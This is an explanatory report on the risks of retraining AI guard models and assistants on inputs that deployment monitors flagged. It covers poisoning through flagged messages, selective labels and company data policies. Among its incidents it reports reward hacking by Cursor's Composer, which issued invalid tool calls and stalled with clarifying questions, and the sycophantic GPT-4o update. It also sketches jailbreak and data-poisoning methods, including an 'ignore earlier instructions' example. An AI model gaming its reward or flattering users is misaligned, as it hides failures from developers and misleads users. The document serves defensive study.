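# Risks of retraining AI models on the inputs their deployment monitors flagged

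## How monitor flags become training data

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually run automatic checks alongside them. For example, a shop's chatbot may pass every incoming message through a second program that looks for abuse, and it may show a thumbs-down button under every answer. Any such check or reporting channel is a monitor. A flagged input is one that a monitor marks for attention because it looks harmful, unusual or uncertain, or because a user disliked the result.

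Some companies train on the flagged inputs to improve the monitor or the AI model behind it. They deploy the new version, its monitors flag more inputs, and the company trains again. Engineers call this cycle a data flywheel. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the security company Sangfor already runs such cycles in production. The appeal is that a defence can catch up with a new attack within hours or days. The risk is that people outside the company write the training data, and the current system strongly influences which of their messages the next version is trained on.

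Suppose a toll-road company has a customer-service chatbot. An assistant model, the language model that answers users, handles questions about invoices and accounts. A guard model, a separate and usually much smaller classifier, first labels each message safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with the road operator Transurban, whose Australian tolling service, Linkt, has a similar assistant.

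### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a day and 20 of them are attempts to misuse it. One of the 20 tells the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and explain how to drive through a toll point without paying. This is a jailbreak, a message worded to get a model past its safety rules.

The guard marks 15 of the 20 and lets 5 through. It also marks about 100 of the 9,980 harmless messages, including one from a worried customer who accidentally drove through a toll point and is asking how to pay. Her message is a false positive, a harmless input wrongly marked as harmful. A jailbreak that the guard lets through is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard marks, here about 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, here 25%. By the end of that day, the company has about 115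 flagged messages, most of them from honest customers.

Each flagged message then needs a label, which a staff member or a stronger language model may assign after reading it. A cheaper option is self-training, which uses the monitor's own classification as the label. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a jailbreak detector.

Fifteen attacks are not much to train on, so the company may use proliferation, which means having a language model write many variants of each observed attack as extra training data. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built for reacting quickly to jailbreaks, in which the language model summarises the trick in an observed attack and then applies it to a different harmful request. One toll-dodging message could become hundreds, some of them about card fraud or stolen accounts. The engineers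 also add harmless messages, because a guard trained only on attacks could score perfectly by blocking everything.

The company then retrains the guard. Engineers can adjust a small part of the current version, as Yang and colleagues do, which takes little computing time. They can also start again from the original base model with all the examples kept so far. This takes more computing time, but it makes a bad round easy to undo because they can drop the new examples and go back to the previous version.

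The candidate has to pass tests before release. For a guard, these would cover the new attack, older attacks that the last version could stop, and how many ordinary customer messages it now blocks. An assistant model needs wider checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for ChatGPT updates: automated evaluations on stored questions, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations, and a trial on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage the company compares with those for the existing model.

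The released version changes the inputs that arrive the next day. Attackers try a new trick when the old one stops working, and customers the guard has blocked rephrase their questions or give up and phone the call centre. The company's next batch of flags comes from this altered traffic.

### Where the flags come from

The guard in the example is a policy classifier, meaning a model trained to recognise content that breaks a set of rules. Such classifiers usually produce a score, and the company picks the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers, and a company may accept many of these false positives on purpose. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it judged that a single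 miss in that field could be catastrophic. Retraining can also shift the balance between missed attacks and false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a second set of policy classifiers, separate from the real-time ones, that runs offline after the conversation. Because no user is waiting for an answer, these classifiers can be larger and slower, and they can catch jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed.

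A policy classifier looks for known kinds of harm, while a novelty score measures how far an input lies from anything in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to automatically spot inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If every training message was plain English, a jailbreak encoded as a long string of letters and digits should stand out. Yang and colleagues turn each message into a list of numbers taken from inside the guard and measure its distance from the average safe message and from the average unsafe one, adjusting for how much the training messages vary. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system flags the message and updates the guard. But novelty is a poor stand-in for harm, because a customer's message in Portuguese may score as high as an encoded attack, and a harmful request in everyday English may score low.

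Uncertainty scores can select training data much as flags do. In active learning, they determine which unlabelled examples people label next, usually those the model is least certain about. The toll company might ask its staff to label only the 50 messages that the guard scored closest to even odds. This saves labour, since labelling an obvious case improves the guard very little. But it leaves out every message that the guard misclassified with high confidence, including any attack it scored as clearly safe.

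Users are the remaining source of flags, through reports, ratings and their behaviour in the chat. They notice failures for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a useless answer about an invoice, but their feedback is unreliable. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe the difficulties with a chatbot for NVIDIA's staff: few people give ratings, those who do are more often dissatisfied, most press a button without explaining why, and some commenters blame the wrong thing. One employee asked how many vacation days the company's Canadian staff get, and the system sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, which had the answer. A thumbs-down on that reply would show that something went wrong, but an analyst would still have to find out which component failed. Some thumbs-downs do not indicate a fault, as when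 a driver gives one to a correct answer because the toll was high.

Companies sometimes retrain safety systems without using flagged inputs. For the biology update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and developed new training data from them. OpenAI trained a new model for its Atlas browser agent after its own automated attack testing found a new class of attacks. In both cases the company controlled where the examples came from. When a company trains on flagged inputs, users partly control the examples because they write the inputs.

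### Retraining the guard or retraining the assistant

Developers can train either the assistant or the guard on the flagged inputs. To defend against jailbreaks, they usually choose the guard because of the drawbacks of retraining the assistant. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks, whereas a small separate classifier can be updated much more often. Yang and colleagues add that fine-tuning an assistant for safety, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken its other abilities. Retraining the guard avoids this problem because it doesn't change the assistant.

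Assistants learn more from user reactions than from attacks caught by monitors. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refines the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company logs conversations and filters them for privacy and safety, and paid annotators rank or rewrite the replies. Meta also trains other models to predict user behavior, such as whether someone will continue the conversation within ten minutes. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of several reward signals in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, the signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

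Retraining a guard carries different risks from retraining an assistant. A guard can make only two kinds of error, and engineers can count both on a labelled test set. If retraining makes the guard miss some abuse, other defences may still stop it. Anthropic, for example, lists the model's own safety training, access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. An assistant produces open-ended text, so it can get worse in ways that no existing test covers. Suppose customers give a thumbs-up whenever the assistant promises a refund. An assistant trained on those ratings may start promising refunds that the company does not owe, and the guard would let those promises through because it only looks for abuse.

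An attacker's aims also depend on which model's training data they corrupt. Someone who corrupts a guard's data probably wants to get a particular kind of message through, or to make the guard block honest customers until the company switches it off. An attacker can hope to change the answers other people receive by corrupting the assistant's data.

### The case for retraining on flags

The case for retraining on flagged inputs starts from the poor record of fixed defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes that attackers typically find new ways round defences that used to work, and Peng and colleagues observe that people have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They compare this with image recognition, where a decade of research on models that resist all manipulation has brought limited progress. If nobody can build a defence that withstands every future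 attack, it makes sense to watch for attacks that succeed and fix each weakness quickly.

The large AI companies reason in much the same way. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025, it said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and would have to improve its systems rapidly. OpenAI describes monitors that it updates quickly as new attacks emerge. Such fast updates are technically feasible. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, building a new classifier from reported jailbreaks takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, although deploying it can add days.

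Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not do so in time to stop the answer. If it cannot, the attack produces no flag and fast retraining does not help. *LiSA*, a 2026 paper on guards for AI agents, argues that many deployments see only sparse failures and occasional user reports, which are too little for repeated training. It therefore leaves the guard's parameters unchanged and builds reusable guidance from the reports. This avoids retraining but still requires trusting the reports.

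### Four ways the cycle can go wrong

The cycle can fail because an attacker wrote some of the inputs, the labels are wrong, the flagged inputs are a skewed sample of the traffic, or the model affects its own future data.

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. A prankster might send the toll chatbot dozens of jailbreaks that all mention invoice disputes, so that the retrained guard blocks customers who have a real dispute. The US standards institute NIST includes poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Attackers normally have to find a way to get examples into the training set, but when flagged inputs become training data, they can do it by sending the chatbot messages that its monitor will flag.

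Flagging also concentrates the attacker's messages. Fifty poisoned messages would be only 0.5% of the day's traffic at the toll company. If the guard flags all fifty along with the other 115, the poisoned messages make up 30% of the flagged pile. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that an attacker controls. Adding older training data would lower it, and proliferation could raise it again by turning each poisoned message into many.

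**Wrong labels.** The worried customer's question is a false positive, and a careful reader would label it harmless. Under self-training nobody reads it, so the guard's flag becomes the label and the next version trains on her question as an example of an attack. People also mislabel messages, especially when they see one without the conversation around it. A company that treats every thumbs-down as a sign of a bad answer will train its assistant away from correct answers that customers did not like.

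**A skewed sample.** The selection rule determines which deployment inputs enter the training set. The toll company's rule admits only flagged messages, so attacks make up 13% of the new data, compared with 0.2% of the traffic. Engineers can correct for that by adding ordinary messages. The five missed attacks are harder to deal with, because nobody labels a message that raised no flag. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when the true label is known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. The staff can count the mistaken flags by checking all 115, but they cannot work out the false negative rate, because the attacks that got through are not among the flagged messages.

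The obvious remedy is a random audit, in which people label a random sample of all traffic, including messages that no monitor flagged. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. With 5 missed attacks among 9,885 unflagged messages, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 unflagged messages to expect to find one attack.

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the data on which its next version is trained. Suppose the guard keeps blocking people who ask about accidental toll crossings. Honest customers learn to phone instead, while people trying to dodge the toll keep typing. Most typed questions on the subject then come from toll dodgers, so the new training data supports blocking the topic more strongly than the original data did, even if every label is correct.

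*Agentic Routing* (2026) argues that such loops are avoidable for a router, a component that picks which AI model should handle each step of a task. A router need not copy its predecessors' mistakes if the logs record outcomes as well as choices, because a bad choice then appears in the data as a failure that the next version can learn to avoid. This requires logs that cover enough alternative choices in similar situations, and a correction for the fact that an earlier router made the choices. The first requirement is hard to meet for a guard model. When it blocks a message, the assistant never answers, so the log holds no outcome that could show whether the block was a mistake.

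## Company policies and incident reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each let people opt out of having their conversations used to train the company's AI models. Only Anthropic says outright that it may still train on an opted-out conversation if a monitor flags it.

### What the companies allow themselves to do

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses a person's chats if they have allowed it, if they have opted in another way, such as by joining a tester programme, or if its systems flag a conversation for safety review. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to better enforce its usage rules, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", which handles misuse. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, warns that opting out is therefore not absolute.

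The exception appears in almost the same words in Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, which was online by May 2024. At that time Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer conversations, so the only consumer chats it could use were those that had been flagged or that people had volunteered.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also trains Claude, its assistant model, on flagged chats. The phrase about the Safeguards team suggests that it uses these chats to train only guard models and similar tools. But Anthropic's general notice on model training lists flagged inputs and outputs as a source of training data, alongside feedback and opted-in chats, without limiting their use to safety tools. The notice adds that Anthropic may use the same material at several stages of training and again for newer models. Both documents could be accurate if Anthropic uses flagged chats only for safety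 tools, but it does not say this.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the retention periods for consumer accounts. The company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. It keeps chats that came with feedback for five years, and chats from people who allow training for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies them. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. Anthropic can therefore hold a score for five years after the flagged chat is gone. During that time, it could see that the chat had been scored as dangerous but could not reread the chat to check whether the score was right.

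OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Under its *Europe privacy policy*, OpenAI can check any content for misuse and keep content that it banned even after the user deletes it. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists investigating abuse and improving models as separate reasons for staff to read conversations, and opting out stops only the second. So an OpenAI employee may read a flagged chat from someone who opted out, but the company states no exception for flagged chats that would let it train on them.

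OpenAI also uses some flagged material without retraining any model. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company compares uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that its child safety team has already flagged. A wrong entry in such a list affects copies of one image, whereas a wrong label in a training set can change how a classifier treats many similar images.

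Google's policy is less clear. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when users of the Gemini assistant turn off the Keep Activity setting, Google keeps their chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its AI models unless they send feedback, which can include the previous 24 hours of chats. Google still uses the chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. In its explanation for European and British users, Google gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of using data to protect people. It does not say whether a safety classifier counts as one of the AI models it promises not to train. If it doesn't count, Google may be doing much the same as Anthropic.

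Business customers usually get stronger protection. Some have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and answers after processing a request. Since 9 June 2026, customers with such agreements have had to accept 30 days of retention to use Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Approved staff may read a conversation only if a monitor flags potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and their software stops them from copying or exporting it. The rule gives Anthropic's monitors more data to check. Anthropic describes the purpose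 as trust and safety and does not mention training, so the rule does not show that its guard models get more training data.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI committed to keep offering zero data retention and previewed an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the alert but not the content. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. Customers can choose to share more, for instance when they appeal. This keeps business secrets away from OpenAI's staff, but they cannot check whether a flag was correct or turn the flagged input into a training example unless the customer shares it.

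### When only flagged chats are eligible

Under Anthropic's exception, flagged conversations are the only ones the company may train on from people who have opted out, apart from chats with feedback. If these people hold one million conversations in a month and monitors flag 1% of them, the company may train on those 10,000 but not on the other 990,000.

Data from other users dilutes the effect. If people who allow training have another million conversations, and monitors flag 1% of those too, the company has 1,010,000 conversations to draw on. About 2% of them are flagged, twice the rate in the traffic. Engineers can correct that ratio, but they can do less about the missing harmless examples. Suppose nurses opt out more often because they discuss patients. The company then has few ordinary questions about drug doses from nurses, but it has every such question that a monitor mistook for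 abuse. Those mistakes are excellent training data if a careful reader labels them as harmless. Under self-training, the next guard learns to treat them as attacks, and it sees few ordinary questions from nurses that would correct the error.

Even if staff could audit a random sample of unflagged chats from users who had opted out, the exception would not let the company add those chats to the training set. If an attacker opts out and their jailbreak gets past every monitor, the jailbreak therefore stays out of the training data.

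The size of these effects is unknown. Anthropic's policies allow it to train on flagged chats but don't include figures for how many people opt out or how many flagged chats the company uses.

### Attackers who reached the training data

Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay is probably the best-known example of users corrupting a system that learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Gradient Flow, a technology publication, cites Tay as a real-world case of poisoning because people quickly taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages.

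Hostile users clearly wrote the abusive inputs to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, since much of the abuse happened in public. How much Tay learned from them is less certain. Users could tell the chatbot to repeat what they typed, which a program can do without training on the text, and some of its worst posts were produced this way. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but did not publish the technical detail needed to distinguish repetition from learning. In either case, the abuse arrived in ordinary messages, and monitor flags played no known part.

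Gmail's spam filter is a closer match for a guard model, because it sorts messages into wanted and unwanted and learns from people's corrections. Bursztein (2018), who was working on Google's defences against abuse at the time, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to exploit those corrections. They reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

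The spammers hoped to lower the filter's estimate that their emails were spam. Suppose a simplified filter has seen a certain phrase in 900 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones, so it treats an email with that phrase as 90% likely to be spam. The spammers send 800 more emails with the phrase to accounts they control and report them all as legitimate. The filter now has 900 examples of each kind, and its estimate falls to 50%. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. With a limit of five reports per account, the spammers would need 160 accounts to submit the 800 reports.

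The attackers in the Gmail case wrote the emails and also falsely labeled them through a reporting button. Many of these labels probably overrode a flag the filter had already raised, since people normally use "not spam" to rescue an email from the spam folder. Bursztein is certain that the attempts took place, but he does not say whether any of them changed what Gmail let through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so spammers who skewed one classifier would still have had to get past the others. The reporting channel apparently remains open, since the Daily Dot understands that marking emails as spam or not spam still trains the filter.

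In a case involving VirusTotal, the bad data came more directly through monitor flags. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan, and security companies use the shared samples and results. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% alike, and all of them had the same compile time, the recorded time at which code was turned into a runnable program.

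AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which researchers discovered that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite a ransomware file into mutant variants. Some of the variants no longer ran, but antivirus companies still classified them as the same ransomware. This resembles proliferation, except that an outsider produced the variants and nobody checked that they still worked. A classifier trained on them could learn to associate the rewriting tool's quirks with ransomware and flag harmless programs that share them.

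MITRE, an American research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists it as a real incident with an unknown actor. There is strong evidence that someone manufactured the samples, but harm to any particular model is inferred, because the record includes no measurements of a classifier before and after it trained on them. The motive is also unknown, and the uploader may only have been testing which variants the scanners would catch.

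### The GPT-4o update

User data can push a model in a bad direction even without an attack. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

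OpenAI had combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

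A modest change in weighting can have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and ratings have 30%, the frank answer scores 0.71 overall and the flattering one 0.69. If ratings have 40%, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Once the weight on ratings passes one third, reinforcement learning makes flattering answers more likely, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

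OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the release process. In a small A/B test with real users, those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

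The trial's good result was weak evidence that the new reward signal was safe, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who reward flattery when they supply the training data will probably reward it again in the trial. A useful check would have needed a measure that flattery could not improve, such as whether the model still pointed out flaws in people's plans.

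The expert staff who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the problem. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update when the evaluations and the trial both looked good. It released the update and later admitted this was the wrong call.

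The release reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI had a known earlier version to restore, it could fix the problem for users without first working out the cause.

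OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B results looked good.

The failure fits the "wrong labels" route. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but OpenAI used it in training as evidence that the answer was good. OpenAI is more cautious about the cause than many retellings of the episode, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing that each change "may have played a part". It also saw the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without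 the ratings signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift the ratings caused.

The data in this case came from user ratings, and there are no reports that safety monitors were involved. Users can flag a bad answer with a thumbs-down, but they can also reward an answer with a thumbs-up. Dishonest users could exploit these ratings, and researchers have poisoned such ratings in experiments.

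Companies can also pay people to judge the answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. Leaked internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor has less reason than the user to enjoy an answer that flatters the user, so the contractor's rating may be more useful for reducing sycophancy. However, this review puts users' privacy at risk. The contractors do not see usernames and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review to improve its models.

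### Retraining every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, was public by March 2026 and describes a much faster cycle at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live user sessions. Each round starts with billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model and runs a set of tests on it. If the results show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. Each round takes about five hours.

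Cursor retrains quickly so that the data in each round comes entirely or almost entirely from the version it is about to adjust. Training on responses from an older version would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users. Working quickly can reduce that risk, but it leaves people less time to inspect each version.

Published results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5 show modest improvements. The measure of whether the model's edits stayed in a user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

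Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which training leads a model to score well without doing what its developers want. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it.

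If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, a genuine attempt averages −0.6 points on a task where Composer succeeds one time in five. A broken call scored nothing because Cursor discarded the example. Training on such a task makes genuine attempts less likely, so broken calls can become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

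Cursor's rule for selecting training data was faulty. It excluded outputs that an automatic check had marked, which is the opposite of training on whatever a monitor flags. The model's own behaviour determined which of its failures were left out, so the skewed sample also created a feedback loop.

In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it did not write, so the reward treated avoiding a difficult edit as better than attempting one. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking them. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

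The causes are clearer in these two cases than in the GPT-4o episode, because Cursor's engineers identified a specific rule each time and changed it. But all the evidence comes from Cursor, which gives no measurements of the broken tool calls before and after the fix. Users' responses to Composer's work supplied the main training signal, and neither case involved safety flags.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. Cheating on a simulated task produces a higher score, but a real user who needs working code will object, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that this requires a reward that captures what users want. Their second case shows why that is difficult. The model asked more and more questions, and users' reactions did not correct this. The company found the problem because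 it was separately tracking how often the model edited code. GPT-4o's users were even less help at first, since those in the trial seemed to like the faulty version.

### Failures and successes that nobody reports

Somebody noticed every one of these incidents. Tay posted in public, ChatGPT users could see the flattery, and Cursor had a chart of editing rates. A damaged guard model might leave much less evidence. If retraining taught it to accept jailbreaks written as legal contracts, it would not flag those attacks, and the attackers would not complain. The company would find out only if another monitor caught the attacks, or if its staff tested that style of jailbreak or labelled some unflagged traffic.

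Companies also choose which known problems to disclose. A spam filter's owner has good reason not to tell spammers which attacks worked. OpenAI could hardly have hidden a change that ChatGPT's users had already seen, but it could have fixed a similar fault in an internal safety classifier without telling anyone. Published incidents therefore over-represent failures that the public can see.

These reports also don't include enough information to calculate a failure rate. Jackson and colleagues describe two serious problems but don't say how many versions Cursor trained or how many it rejected before release. A five-hour cycle that never stopped would produce about 33 versions in a week. Two serious problems would suggest a fragile process if there were 30 rounds, but a fairly reliable one if there were 3,000. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous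 May, but didn't say how many used ratings as a reward.

Successful retraining rounds attract even less attention. When a guard trained on recent flags blocks later attacks, outsiders have nothing to report, and companies may prefer not to tell attackers how it improved. Cursor's A/B results are a rare published example of gains from live data, but they concern coding rather than safety.

None of these incidents involved a guard model that got worse after its developer retrained it on flagged conversations with an AI assistant. That is the practice Anthropic's policy most clearly permits, and the nearest public cases concern spam and malware. There may be no reported failures because the practice usually works, because companies rarely train on flagged chats, or because they fail to notice the damage.

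## Mathematical models of retraining on a selected sample

Company reports don't contain the numbers needed to calculate how much harm retraining on flagged inputs could do. However, researchers have built mathematical models of simpler systems in which each decision determines the data used for the next. Each result depends on particular assumptions, and repeated retraining on flagged inputs meets only some of them.

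### Labels that exist only for flagged inputs

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains the problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a program that predicts well for them may predict badly for those the judge kept in jail. The same problem arises when a company labels only the inputs its monitor flags.

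Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 inputs in a month. Of these, 8,000 contain a familiar harm, and the monitor flags 90% of them. Another 2,000 contain a new harm, such as a recent jailbreak style, and the monitor flags only 10% of those. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 harmless inputs.

| | All inputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Expected in a random audit of 50,000 unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
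| Familiar harm | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 | about 41 |
| New harm | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | about 92 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 | about 49,870 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 17,300 | 982,700 | 50,000 |

Staff who check all 17,300 flags will find that 57% of them are harmless. They cannot tell that the new harm makes up 20% of all harmful inputs, because it makes up only 2.7% of the harmful inputs they see. The next version of the monitor trains on 36 examples of the familiar harm for each example of the new one, although the ratio in the traffic is four to one.

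Reviewers also make mistakes. If they label 10% of the harmless flags as harmful, they add 990 false examples of harm to the training set. That is almost five times the number of real examples of the new harm, and about 12% of everything labelled harmful. Under self-training, all 9,900 harmless flags become false examples.

The flagged set is also a poor test of new versions. Suppose candidate A catches 95% of the familiar harm and 5% of the new harm, while B catches 85% and 80%. If these rates hold for both flagged and unflagged inputs, A finds 93% of the harmful inputs in the flagged set and B finds 85%, so the company picks A. But across all traffic, A finds 77% of the harmful inputs and B finds 84%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the evaluation data come from the same decision system people are trying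 to improve.

Reviewers should find about 92 cases of the new harm in a random audit of 50,000 unflagged inputs. Each audited input represents about 20 unflagged ones, so the company can estimate that its monitor missed about 1,800 cases. Sampling error could easily shift that estimate by 380 in either direction, but the audit would still show that the new harm is common.

The audit is less useful as training data. Unless engineers give the audited cases extra weight, adding them to the flagged ones raises the new harm's share of the harmful examples only from 2.7% to 3.9%. Careful labelling matters a great deal because nearly all the audited inputs are harmless. If reviewers mislabel 1% of those harmless inputs, they produce about 500 false cases of harm alongside 133 real ones.

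### Why reweighting the flags is not enough

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem in probabilities. X represents the recorded features of a case, Y its true label, and D = 1 a decision that lets people learn that label, which for a monitor is a flag. The company wants to know P(Y | X), the probability that an input with certain features is harmful. Training on flagged inputs instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the same probability among inputs the monitor flagged.

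Statisticians often correct for selection with inverse probability weighting, which gives rarely selected cases more weight. If the monitor flags a kind of input 10% of the time, each flagged input counts as ten. This appears to work perfectly in the example, where the 200 flagged cases of the new harm count as 2,000, the 7,200 familiar ones as 8,000, and the 9,900 harmless ones as 990,000.

The correction assumes positivity, meaning that every case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so nobody learns whether they would have returned to court.

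Monitors usually violate positivity more thoroughly than judges do. A monitor with a fixed threshold normally gives the same input the same score every time, so the chance of a flag is either 0 or 1. The 10% catch rate for the new harm therefore means that 200 cases scored above the threshold, probably because they resembled the familiar harm, and 1,800 scored below it, not that each case had a one-in-ten chance of being flagged. Counting each of the 200 cases ten times gives the company 2,000 examples of the easily recognised kind but still none of the kind its monitor misses.

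Selection by a monitor is in one respect easier to correct for than selection by a judge, because a monitor's score usually depends only on data that engineers can log, whereas a judge may react to something in the courtroom that the case file leaves out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results under two conditions. Whether a label is missing must depend only on the recorded data and chance, and every kind of case must have at least some minimum chance of being labeled. A company with good logs could meet the first condition. To meet the second, it would also have to send a random share of low-scoring inputs to reviewers.

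De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way to fill in missing labels that takes fewer resources. Where experts almost always make the same decision, engineers treat that decision as the true label. The researchers tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The county observes whether a case led to a child's removal from home only if a call worker chose to have it investigated. In a version of the data with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated cases performed badly on cases that call workers would confidently have rejected. Tests on investigated cases alone did not reveal this weakness, but adding the labels based on expert agreement corrected it.

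This method relies on consistent decisions being correct, which is often plausible for experienced people but much less so for a monitor facing a new attack. In the worked example, a company that accepted its monitor's confident decisions might label every unflagged input harmless. Of the 2,000 cases of the new harm, 1,800 would then carry the wrong label, and the next version would learn to let such cases through.

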